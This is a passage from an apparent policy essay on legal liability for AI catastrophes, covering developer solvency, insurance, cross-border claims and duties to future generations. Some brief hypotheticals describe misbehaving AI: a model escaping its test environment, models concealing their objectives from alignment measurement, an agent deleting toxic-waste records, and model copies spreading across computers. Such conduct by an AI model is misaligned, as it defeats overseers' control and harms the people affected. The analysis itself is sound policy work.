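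The company has also promised to spend a great deal. The commitments below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The payments outside the total come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The quarterly results come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

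| Anthropic's finances | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash on hand, October filing | $131 billion |
| Raised in the November share sale | $81.3 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $0.6 billion |
| Commitments due within 12 months of September 30, 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Commitments expected before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| All purchase and lease commitments, to 2045 | $900.9 billion |
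| Further estimated computing payments outside that total | $150 billion to $175 billion |

The first two rows add up to about $212 billion. That is an upper estimate, because the company has had bills to pay since the summer and, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), receives nothing from shares that existing shareholders sell. After paying a $100 billion judgment, it would have about $112 billion left for the $70.7 billion due within the year. It could probably survive if its customers stayed.

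Many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice, while the company owes much of its computing bill whether or not anyone uses the computers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of June, customers had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future business. Four quarters like the last one would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the commitments due in the same period, though revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still meet its obligations. That is sensible protection against weak demand, but a catastrophe could bring weak demand and an enormous legal judgment at the same time.

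A $500 billion judgment would exceed the $212 billion by $288 billion. Anthropic could try to raise the difference by selling new shares. The market briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and $288 billion is about 14% of that. A shortage of cash alone would therefore not make Anthropic judgment-proof at $500 billion. But the valuation depends on the profits investors expect, and a disaster caused by the company's own model would give them a strong reason to stop expecting those profits. If the value fell by 90%, the whole company would be worth less than the $288 billion it needed to raise.

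Other developers may be much poorer. A small company that releases an open model could cause a comparable loss and have almost no money to pay for it, so it would have less to fear from a lawsuit.

### Where victims rank when a developer fails

If a developer cannot pay everyone it owes, an American bankruptcy court decides who gets what. Secured lenders are paid first, out of the assets that secure their loans. The costs of the bankruptcy follow, along with some wages and taxes. People whom the company injured usually come next, ahead of shareholders, who come last. The injured are in the same group as unpaid suppliers and ordinary bondholders, and everyone in that group gets the same fraction of what they are owed.

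The long computing contracts can create rival claims. Most of the $900.9 billion is for computing that suppliers have yet to provide, so the full amount is not a debt today. A bankrupt developer can usually reject such a contract, which leaves the supplier with a claim for its loss. The supplier can reduce that loss by renting the computers to someone else. If the whole market for AI computing had collapsed after the accident, the supplier might find no other customer, and its claim would be much larger.

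Suppose a developer fails with $100 billion of assets. Secured lenders take $20 billion, and bankruptcy costs, wages and taxes take $5 billion, which leaves $75 billion. Victims claim $500 billion and suppliers $250 billion. The $75 billion covers a tenth of these claims, so the victims get $50 billion and the suppliers $25 billion. That leaves the victims with $450 billion of uncovered losses before any insurance or government money. Without the suppliers' claims, the victims would have received all $75 billion.

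A legislature could require that victims be paid before suppliers and bondholders. Suppliers would then have a reason to ask about a developer's safeguards before signing a 20-year contract, although they would also charge more for the extra risk. In this example, victims would receive another $25 billion but would still be $425 billion short.

### Why nobody can insure against extinction

When American government agencies decide which safety rules are worth their cost, they value preventing a death at about $10 million or somewhat more. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, or about 700 years of the world's current economic output. This calculation stretches the $10 million figure well beyond its purpose, because the figure is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks, and few would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death. The total also leaves out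 everyone who might have lived later.

Even an insurer with enough capacity could not compensate anyone for extinction, because nobody would be left to claim or to pay. It could sell cover against extinction and collect premiums every year, certain that it would never pay out.

The risk can still be priced before a catastrophe happens. If a developer's work carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, the expected loss at $10 million a life would be $80 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. No company could pay a charge based on that estimate, so anyone who believes it has a case for stopping the work instead of taxing it.

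### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for punitive damages after near misses, which are smaller harms that could have been catastrophes. The victims of a near miss are alive and can sue, and the developer still has money to pay them. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil would drop that requirement and base the amount on the size of the risk the developer took.

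Suppose a developer's conduct carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, for an expected loss of $1 billion. The same conduct has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a near miss, in which a model escapes its test environment and does $50 million of damage before anyone stops it. To make the developer bear the catastrophe's expected loss, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the near miss happened, because a tenth of $10 billion is $1 billion.

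Weil's rule handles the judgment-proof problem surprisingly well. If a developer with $100 billion of assets expected to pay only after the catastrophe itself, its expected liability would be $10 million (a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing everything). Under the rule, it would be $1 billion. The developer could also pay the $10 billion and stay in business, knowing that repeating the conduct would be very expensive.

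American constitutional law is a serious obstacle to such an award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would be lawful. The award here is 200 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and those people are the reason for Weil's damages. A statute with a formula for the damages would give developers fair warning, but it would still have to be constitutional. A fee that developers paid to the government in advance would avoid the problem and would not depend on a near miss.

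Estimating the risk is just as much of a problem. In the example, the right award would be $100 million if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million, and $100 billion if it were one in a thousand. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by more than a factor of a thousand, and a jury would have to choose between them after hearing about an accident that actually caused $50 million of damage.

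Developers would also have much more to gain by hiding near misses. OpenAI took days to publicly identify itself as the source of the Hugging Face intrusion, even though the likely damages were modest. With $10 billion at stake, a company might investigate less thoroughly or write less down. Weil's proposal would therefore need strong reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers. Finally, punitive damages generally rank behind ordinary claims when an American company is liquidated. They deter a developer that expects to stay solvent, but do little to deter one already close to failure.

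### Whether insurance makes developers safer

Insurers can help prevent accidents, even if they could never pay for the worst ones. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to insure the most careless. American boiler insurers sent out inspectors in the nineteenth century, and car insurers fund crash tests today. Trout and colleagues hope that insurers will do the same for AI.

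In the earlier $500 billion example, with full insurance at a fair price, the premium would be $5 billion (1% of the loss) without the safeguard and $2.5 billion with it. Installing the $1 billion safeguard would save the developer $2.5 billion in premiums, so the developer would install it, and its financial interest would match society's.

But the developer would not buy that policy voluntarily. Without insurance, it expects to lose 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so it has no reason to spend $5 billion to avoid that loss. Shavell drew the same conclusion about judgment-proof companies in general, and this is the best argument for making insurance compulsory.

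Compulsory insurance is exposed to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. If the insurer cannot tell whether a safeguard works, it has to charge the same premium either way. The developer then saves nothing by installing the safeguard, and is less careful than it would have been without insurance. This is a real danger with frontier models because even their developers have trouble measuring how they will behave. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that it may become less able to measure its models' alignment because the models have become better at concealing their objectives. An insurer with less access would find this measurement even harder.

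Insurers also lack the records of past losses they normally use to set prices. CSIS treats filling that gap as a prerequisite for its other recommendations, and wants governments to license independent organisations to check developers against agreed standards. Such checks would help an insurer distinguish good safeguards from bad ones, but the insurer still wouldn't know whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1% or 0.01%, a difference that changes the fair premium a hundredfold.

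Cyber insurance is a similar market. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021) that insurers had done less to improve their customers' security than many people had hoped. Insurers became stricter after heavy losses from ransomware, requiring basic precautions such as a second login step once they had paid enough claims to know what worked. If they learned about AI catastrophes the same way, great harm would occur before they knew which precautions to require.

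Insurers' limited capacity weakens the price signal further. Suppose the law required $10 billion of cover, far more than any developer is known to have. The safeguard would cut a fair premium from $100 million to $50 million. Adding the $500 million that the developer saves on its own account brings the benefit to $550 million, so the developer would still reject the $1 billion safeguard.

An insurer's power to refuse cover would influence developers more than its prices would. If a developer could not legally deploy a model without cover, an insurer could make the $1 billion safeguard a condition of the policy, whatever the premium. That would work only if every insurer required the safeguard, because a developer could otherwise choose one that didn't. A mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers, would have less reason to attract business by dropping the condition, because its members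 would pay for each other's accidents.

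## What protects people in countries that do not build the models?

A victim outside the United States has to prove roughly what an American victim does, and also has to pursue the claim across a border. No treaty settles who pays when an AI model built in one country harms people in another. The nearest precedents concern fumes from a smelter, hazardous industries in general, and a satellite that fell on Canada.

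### Exposure is worldwide, but control is not

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies, and the best openly downloadable models mostly come from China. A few companies also dominate the supply chain. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reports that in the third quarter of 2024 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processing units, the chips behind most AI models. Three American companies controlled over two-thirds of the world's cloud computing.

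People in every country are exposed to the risks of frontier AI. An attacker in one country can rent a model from a second and use it against a hospital in a third. A fault in a widely used model could also spread around the world, much as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in July 2024. That update, which did not involve an AI failure, crashed about 8.5 million computers.

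Large markets have some leverage over developers. The European Union can set conditions because developers want to sell to its 450 million people. UNCTAD points out that companies have less need for good relations with smaller countries. If a country of five million people made the same demands, a developer could stop selling there, and the country would lose the model's benefits while still being exposed to harm from its use elsewhere.

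Most countries have also had little part in writing international rules. UNCTAD cites a 2024 count by a UN advisory body in which 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of seven major AI governance initiatives. The gap narrowed in August 2025, when the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. Neither can give orders to developers, but nor can most of the seven initiatives, which are largely statements of principle. Joining them would have given the 118 countries some influence over the wording but no right to compensation.

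### Who gets the models that help defenders

In June 2026, the American government effectively barred anyone who was not a US national from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*. On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). These were more than 100 companies and institutions, and The Business Times' headline, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026), described them as American. The episode is evidence of how suddenly foreigners can lose access, but it may not reflect who has access now, because Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models.

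The restriction had a serious purpose. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explained that Fable 5 could help with advanced cybersecurity work and that the same tools can aid attackers. Keeping a model away from foreign attackers protects foreign hospitals as well as American ones. But this works only while attackers have nothing comparable, and they too can download open models like the one Hugging Face used.

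American companies' access to frontier models protects other countries to some extent. If an American company uses a model to find a flaw in widely used software, the software's maker can send the fix to customers everywhere. That doesn't help a ministry whose software was written by a local firm, or a clinic that rarely installs updates. The clinic may be worse off, because attackers can study a published fix to learn where the flaw was.

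Some governments have responded by trying to build their own models. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that fears over access sped up the country's effort to develop one for defending critical infrastructure. Most countries lack South Korea's large technology industry and could not follow its example. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* (Matthew Ferren, Council on Foreign Relations) argues that the restrictions were also undermining America's own cybersecurity, and that the government needed to keep its allies' support. Even if Washington took that advice, countries that are not close allies might still have to wait for access.

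### A patient in Kenya makes a claim

Suppose an attacker uses an American developer's model to shut down a hospital in Nairobi. Wanjiru, a dialysis patient who has never used the model, misses her treatment and suffers a permanent injury that costs her $40,000 in medical bills and lost earnings. Nobody can find the attacker, so she wants the developer to pay.

Wanjiru could sue in Kenya, where the injury happened, or in California, where the developer has its headquarters. A California court would have power over the developer but could decline the case if another country's court was more suitable. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), the California Supreme Court upheld an order suspending claims by the families of Norwegian and Swedish heart-valve patients against the Californian manufacturer, so that Scandinavian courts could hear them. The manufacturer had promised to accept those courts'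 jurisdiction and pay their final judgments. A similar promise from the developer would spare Wanjiru the problem of enforcing a Kenyan judgment.

The court that hears the case won't necessarily apply its own law. Many courts apply the law of the place where the harm occurred, which here is Kenya. A California judge would instead compare the two places' interests in the case, and might still choose Kenyan law. The choice of law could change the damages several times over, and therefore whether any lawyer would take the case.

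Wanjiru then has to show that the attacker used this developer's model, that the attack would probably have failed without it, and that the missed treatment caused her injury. Her doctors can help with the last point, but the best evidence for the other two may be in the developer's records in California. American federal law allows a judge to order a company to hand over evidence for use in a foreign lawsuit. But Wanjiru must first know which company to ask, and if the attacker ran an open model on a private computer, no developer will have records of its use.

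She might win in Kenya and still not be paid. If the developer has no assets there, she has to ask a California court to enforce the judgment, and no treaty requires it to. California generally enforces foreign money judgments, but not if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant by standards that American judges accept. A developer with no office or customers in Kenya would have a good argument that the Kenyan court lacked jurisdiction. Its lawyers might advise it to stay away from the Kenyan trial, since taking part could weaken that argument.

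Suppose Wanjiru has an even chance of identifying the model, then an even chance of proving fault and causation, and a 60% chance of collecting if she wins. Her overall chance of being paid is 15%, so her $40,000 claim is worth $6,000, probably less than the cost of lawyers in two countries. If 1,000 patients with similar injuries sued together, their claims would be worth $6 million, and a law firm might take the case for a share of the proceeds.

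*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead. Even if he had won in Australia, the judgment might have been hard to enforce in the United States, because a 2010 American law restricts the enforcement of foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protections for speech.

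Suing a local company may be easier than suing a foreign developer. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. A patient who receives dangerous advice can sue the firm at home, even though the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. But a local firm may be small, and it may be uninsured if the country's insurance market is weak.

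### The no-harm rule

Kenya's government could raise the matter with the American government. It would probably rely on the no-harm rule, which comes from a dispute over a Canadian company's smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged land across the border in Washington State. The two countries agreed to arbitration in 1935, and the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (2006) reprints the tribunal's two awards. According to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, the tribunal awarded $78,000 in 1938 for damage since 1932. In 1941, it ruled that no state may allow the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing".

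The ruling may be of only limited help to victims of private AI developers. The tribunal held Canada responsible even though a private company ran the smelter, but the modern rule generally requires states only to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm. The American government would not break this rule if it supervised a developer properly and an accident happened anyway, and residual risk is largely the risk of such accidents.

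It is also unclear how far the rule extends beyond pollution. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), which concerned mines that damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice said more broadly that states must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate other states' rights. A UN group of experts applied the same idea to computer networks in 2015, but only as a voluntary norm. Kenya would also struggle to get its case heard, because the Court needs both governments' consent and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. The *Trail Smelter* arbitration took place only because Canada agreed to it.

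In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue for a more demanding duty, under which states are already obliged to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though nobody knows how large that risk is. They base this duty on the right to life combined with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious or irreversible harm. A duty to act in advance would suit the risk of extinction, because no court could deal with the harm afterwards.

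The argument faces two legal difficulties. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the precautionary principle means. The United States has also long maintained that its obligations under the main treaty on civil and political rights cover only people within its territory, which would exclude Wanjiru. The argument could help her government in negotiations, but would be a weak basis for a $40,000 claim.

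### Principles for accidents despite precautions

The International Law Commission, a UN body that develops international law, addressed this gap in its *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), which assume that a state has done its duty to prevent harm and that harm has crossed the border anyway. The principles cover activities that are likely to cause significant harm and those that are unlikely to cause harm but could be disastrous. The Commission chose not to list the activities because technology would soon make any list out of date, so the principles can apply to AI without naming it.

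The Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) gives the eight principles in full. The operator, whoever controls the activity when the accident happens, should be liable without proof of fault and should have insurance or another financial guarantee. In suitable cases, states should also require industry-wide funds. If these are not enough, the state where the activity takes place should make additional money available. Foreign victims should have remedies there as good as those of local victims. Wanjiru would then get a hearing in California on the same terms as a Californian patient, and other money would be available if the developer's ran out.

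But the principles do not bind anyone. The United Nations General Assembly only took note of them. They also cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". Wanjiru's injury is physical, but a developer could argue that software on a distant server is not the kind of activity the Commission had in mind. Stolen medical records would be harder to bring under the principles. Harm that builds up gradually could qualify, but the Commission observes that such claims are uncommon because the cause is hard to prove.

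### The satellite that fell on Canada

Governments have accepted a much stricter rule for space. Under the UN General Assembly's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), the "launching state" must pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, however careful it was. The convention sets no limit on the amount. A state is a launching state if it launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility, so it is liable when private companies launch from its soil.

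The victim's government normally makes the claim through diplomatic channels, so the victim does not need to win a lawsuit first. If the two governments fail to settle within a year, either can demand a three-member commission, whose decision is binding only if both governments have agreed to be bound. A victim whose government does not want to antagonize the launching state may get no compensation through this process, although the convention still allows the victim to sue in ordinary courts.

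The rule was first tested in January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over Canada and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Some pieces were radioactive enough to kill. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) puts the cost to Canada of the search and clean-up at nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed only about C$6 million, leaving out the staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway.

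The satellite debris killed no one, so Canada had to show that its clean-up costs counted as damage. It argued in its statement of claim, part of the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), that debris which made land unfit for use was "damage to property". The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981, about half the claim, without expressly admitting liability. Canadian taxpayers paid the rest. The two governments settled without a commission, so there is no ruling on whether a hospital could recover the cost of clearing an intruder out of its computers.

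Canada recovered only half its claim, after three years, but it did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless. It also knew which country to claim against, because the Soviet Union had registered the launch and one fragment bore Cyrillic lettering. The victim of an AI-assisted attack may have no such evidence.

### Could the same rules work for AI?

| | No-harm rule | 2006 principles | Space convention |
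|---|---|---|---|
| Damage covered | Serious harm across a border; application to software is disputed | Significant harm to people, property or the environment through physical consequences | Death, injury and damage to property |
| Who pays | The state, if it failed to take reasonable care | The operator without proof of fault, then other funds and the state | The launching state without proof of fault |
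| Does the state answer for a private firm? | For its own failure to control the firm | It should make up any shortfall | Yes |
| Legal force | Binding as customary law | None | Binding on states that joined |
| Openly downloadable model | Perhaps the state that carelessly allowed its release | Probably whoever runs the copy | No obvious launching state |

The space convention would suit Wanjiru best, because her government could claim from the American government without proving fault. Washington could pass much of the cost to the developer. It already requires rocket launch companies to insure against claims by third parties, for up to $500 million. A government that expected to pay for accidents would also have more reason to inspect developers' safeguards beforehand. An AI treaty would still need its own definition of damage, since the convention does not mention lost data or lost business.

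The 2006 principles work poorly for openly downloadable models. A developer in China might release a model, a programmer in Brazil might remove its safeguards, and a criminal in a third country might use it against the hospital. Under the principles, the criminal is probably the operator and will not pay. If a treaty made China pay because the developer was there, China would have a strong reason to stop open releases. That could reduce attacks, but poorer countries would lose models they can run without a foreign government's permission.

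Shared liability is a possible compromise. When satellites from two countries collide and the debris harms a third, the space convention lets the third collect full compensation from either one. The two then divide the bill according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish fault. Under the same rule, China and Brazil would each end up paying $50 million of a $100 million loss if nobody could establish fault. This is simple for the victim, but Brazil might reasonably object to paying half because one programmer did an afternoon of work.

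Such a treaty would need the countries with the leading developers to join, and Tran doubts that the United States and China would cooperate while they compete over AI. They might have some reason to, since American hospitals are exposed to Chinese models and Chinese hospitals to American ones. The United States and the Soviet Union joined the space convention during the Cold War. Cross-border payment also has precedents in nuclear liability treaties and the COVAX fund, which compensated people in poorer countries for vaccine injuries.

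### Does delay cost poorer countries more than the risk?

Some people would object that poorer countries have more to lose from waiting for AI than from its accidents. Where doctors and teachers are scarce, even an imperfect model may be much better than the help people can get now.

There is some good evidence from Kenya that AI can help people in countries that do not build the models. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an OpenAI model that warned them of possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. OpenAI helped to run the study, and patients' own reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the groups, but fewer errors are still a benefit. However, *The Uneven Impact of Generative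 AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) found no average gain among Kenyan entrepreneurs who received an AI business adviser, and the weaker businesses did worse with it.

Suppose a new model would bring a country of 50 million people $20 each in benefits every year, or $1 billion in total. A six-month delay would cost the country $500 million. If the developer used those months to remove a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss there, the delay would save $100 million in expected losses, which is less than it costs. To break even, it would have to remove a 5% chance of that loss. The Nairobi clinics used a model from 2024, so their results are better evidence for the value of having AI at all than for the value of getting the newest model six months sooner.

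The result also depends on who has to wait. Delaying the model everywhere makes attackers wait too, but if only Kenyans have to wait, they go without the benefits while attackers elsewhere can still use the model against them. The objection is much stronger against restrictions by nationality, like the American order of June 2026, than against a worldwide delay to fix a dangerous fault.

Paying victims need not delay anything. If developers financed a fund with 1% of their revenue and passed on the whole cost, a $20 subscription would rise by about 20 cents. A developer might still leave a small market if it faced heavy liability to customers there. Liability to non-users would give it less reason to leave, because it could still be liable if someone abroad used its model to harm people in that country.

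## What is owed to future people, who can neither agree nor sue?

Wanjiru, the dialysis patient in Nairobi, could at least hire a lawyer, but someone born in 2100 cannot object to a model deployed today, and its developer may no longer exist by the time that person could sue. What present people owe those born later depends partly on how a decision affects them. Some people will be born whatever the developer decides, and will inherit any damage. Others will be born only because of the decision. If humanity dies out, many people who would otherwise have lived will never be born.

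### People who inherit the damage

Harm to someone who will exist anyway is the simplest case. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. If someone had buried the glass safely, the same child would have walked through the wood unharmed. Parfit argues that the delay is no excuse, just as distance is no excuse for shooting an arrow into a faraway wood and hitting someone.

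Suppose an AI agent deletes a factory's records of where its toxic waste is buried. Sixty years later, a town builds a school on the site and a pupil falls ill. If the deletion did not affect who was born, it made her worse off, and her moral complaint is as strong as that of a child poisoned tomorrow. But her legal position is much worse. The revised EU Product Liability Directive, for example, normally ends a producer's liability ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

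### The non-identity problem

Suppose a developer can release a model today or spend two years removing a flaw. Releasing it today makes people slightly richer for the next century. But the flaw lets copies of the model spread through the world's computers, and by 2200 they disrupt hospitals and power grids. People living then still have lives worth living, but they are poorer and shorter-lived than people would have been if the developer had waited.

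Maya, born in 2200, seems to have an obvious complaint. Parfit's argument, applied to her, shows why it is hard to say what the complaint is:

1. Maya grew from a particular egg and sperm. If her parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later, it would have been a different child.
2. A widely used model changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. These changes spread, and after a century or two probably nobody is alive who would have been born without the release.
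3. If the developer had waited, Maya would therefore never have existed.
4. Her life is worth living, so it is not worse for her than never existing.
5. The release therefore did not make Maya worse off, and the same is true of everyone else alive in 2200.
6. If an act is wrong only when it makes somebody worse off, the damage in 2200 is no objection to the release.

The law of damages has the same difficulty. A court normally tries to put victims in the position they would have been in without the wrong, but Maya would not have existed without the release.

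Some philosophers accept the conclusion, but Parfit did not. He suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. Comparing the two possible populations explains why the developer should wait, but it gives Maya no complaint of her own. Parfit's principle also does not cover choices that change how many people will live, as releasing an important model probably would.

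### Can the release wrong Maya anyway?

Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, argues that imposing a risk can wrong people who do not yet exist. The argument draws on the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which judges an act by whether it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On Kumar's reading, people assess those principles from general standpoints, such as that of a pedestrian or of a person living long after an AI system's release. A driver who speeds down a street wrongs the people on the pavement without knowing who they are. In the same way, an AI developer can wrong whoever is living in 2200. Anyone in that position could reasonably reject a principle that lets earlier people impose a serious risk for a small gain.

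Kumar supports this with an example in which doctors tell a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because otherwise their child may have severe birth defects. The couple ignore the advice and have a healthy child. Kumar says they still put their child at risk, because risk depends on what they could know when they decided, and they could not know which child they would have. So Maya's complaint does not depend on comparing her life with another she might have had, and it would stand even if the flaw never caused any damage.

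Parfit had raised a different objection. He imagined being a child whose mother could have waited and had a healthier child instead, and said he would waive any right her decision had violated. Maya might do the same, since she is glad to be alive. Kumar replies that the developer has to justify its decision by what it knew at the time, when it could not count on anyone's later gratitude. Maya can blame the developer even if she cannot fully regret what it did.

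*Navigating Nonidentity* questions whether Scanlon's theory allows this. It separates two readings of Kumar's approach, in which the objection belongs either to a type of person or to an actual person who has it because of her type. The article argues that both readings conflict with central features of the theory. Each certainly has a difficulty, since a type is nobody in particular, and Maya, an actual person, has some reason to welcome the release.

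The dispute matters because many people think that duties owed to someone take priority over duties to make the world better in general. If the duty to protect people in 2200 is only a general one, a developer could argue that its present customers come first. That argument fails on Kumar's account. But the account offers little guidance on compensation, because Kumar treats whether someone has been wronged as a separate question from what redress she should get.

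### People who would never exist

Kumar accepts that if extinction means nobody ever comes to hold the standpoint of a future person, the act that caused it may still be wrong, but it has not wronged any future person.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that contractualism accepts only the last two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* attributes a related thought to Jan Narveson, that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On this view, extinction would wrong no one if everyone alive freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered, but an AI catastrophe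 that killed 8 billion people would wrong all of them.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, also count the lives that extinction would prevent. Their most cautious estimate assumes 10 billion people per century for a million years, or 100 trillion future lives. Their main estimate is ten billion times larger because it allows for settling space and conscious computers. Even on the cautious estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

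They apply this to AI with rough guesses. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% or more over the coming century, and think $1 billion of well-aimed spending could prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That reduces the risk by 0.001 percentage points. The benefit depends heavily on who counts:

| Who counts | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
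| 8 billion people alive at the time | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 100 trillion future people | 1 billion | $1 |

Greaves and MacAskill compare such spending with bed nets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000. If only living people count, the nets are about three times better. If future people count, the AI work is 4,000 times better. But $12,500 is also far below the $10 million or so that American agencies will spend to prevent one death, so a rich government that agreed with Finneron-Burns would still have good reason to pay. (Spending on AI safety has grown since 2021, so the next $1 billion would probably achieve less.)

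The 100 trillion lives are also less certain than they look. If humanity had a 1% chance of dying out in every century, it would survive another 100 centuries on average, and there would be about 1 trillion future lives. The cost per life would rise from $1 to $100. People who think extinction is likely for many different reasons should therefore put a lower value on removing just one of those risks.

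In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) sees merit in longtermism but calls it an impractical detour when arguing for action on AI. A release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 living people on average, and Häggström thinks that number alone deserves very serious weight. Adding 10 quadrillion possible descendants, a figure from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, raises the average to 10 billion deaths but leads to a long argument about whether those descendants count. That argument is probably unnecessary for a risk this near, but it matters more for a slow decline that would mostly affect people not yet born.

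### Do small chances add up?

Greaves and MacAskill add up very small benefits to a very large number of people. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, challenges that step. Suppose a driverless train is about to run over an unconscious man, and stopping it would make the passengers late. It seems wrong to let him die no matter how many passengers there are, because many small complaints do not outweigh one person's complaint against dying.

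Curran then imagines Arthur, a philanthropist, who can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. Arthur could instead fund AI safety research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives on average, five times as many as the treatment. But it improves each person's chance of survival by only one in two million, while each patient will die without treatment.

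That comparison is ex ante, because it judges the choice by people's prospects beforehand. An ex post view judges it by what finally happens to people. On that view, there is no group of 50 people whom the research would save, because either the catastrophe happens and 100 million people die, or it doesn't and nobody does. Arthur cannot tell the ten patients that he expects their deaths to save anyone. On Curran's account, both views favour the patients. She sets the non-identity problem aside, so her conclusion would hold even if Kumar had solved it.

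The same reasoning has an awkward result for people alive today. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million residents of a city. A government can either protect the city or treat Donald, a dying patient. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives on average, but each resident's complaint is again very small, so the government would apparently have to treat Donald.

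Curran replies that a programme of many such projects will almost certainly save lives at some point, because disasters happen and precautions such as evacuation plans work, whereas attempts to steer the distant future are much less reliable. She admits that this reply has gaps. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives, for instance, seems well worth having but is hard to justify under strict contractualism. She also suggests that perhaps no moral theory can both require saving the man on the track and permit spending on catastrophic risks.

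Curran's argument applies less well to a developer than to Arthur, who did not create the danger and whose donation barely changes it. If a developer's own model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a delay would halve it, the delay would improve each person's chances by one in 200. That is 10,000 times the improvement Arthur's research offers. A developer could rely on Curran's argument only if its model's risk were already tiny or if it could barely reduce that risk.

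### What a discount rate does

Economists usually count future losses at less than their full value. If *D* is the damage, *r* the yearly discount rate and *t* the number of years until it happens, its present value is *D* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. A small change in the rate makes an enormous difference over long periods:

| Yearly discount rate | Present value of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years | In 500 years |
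|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 3% | $52 billion | $381,000 |
| 5% | $7.6 billion | $25 |

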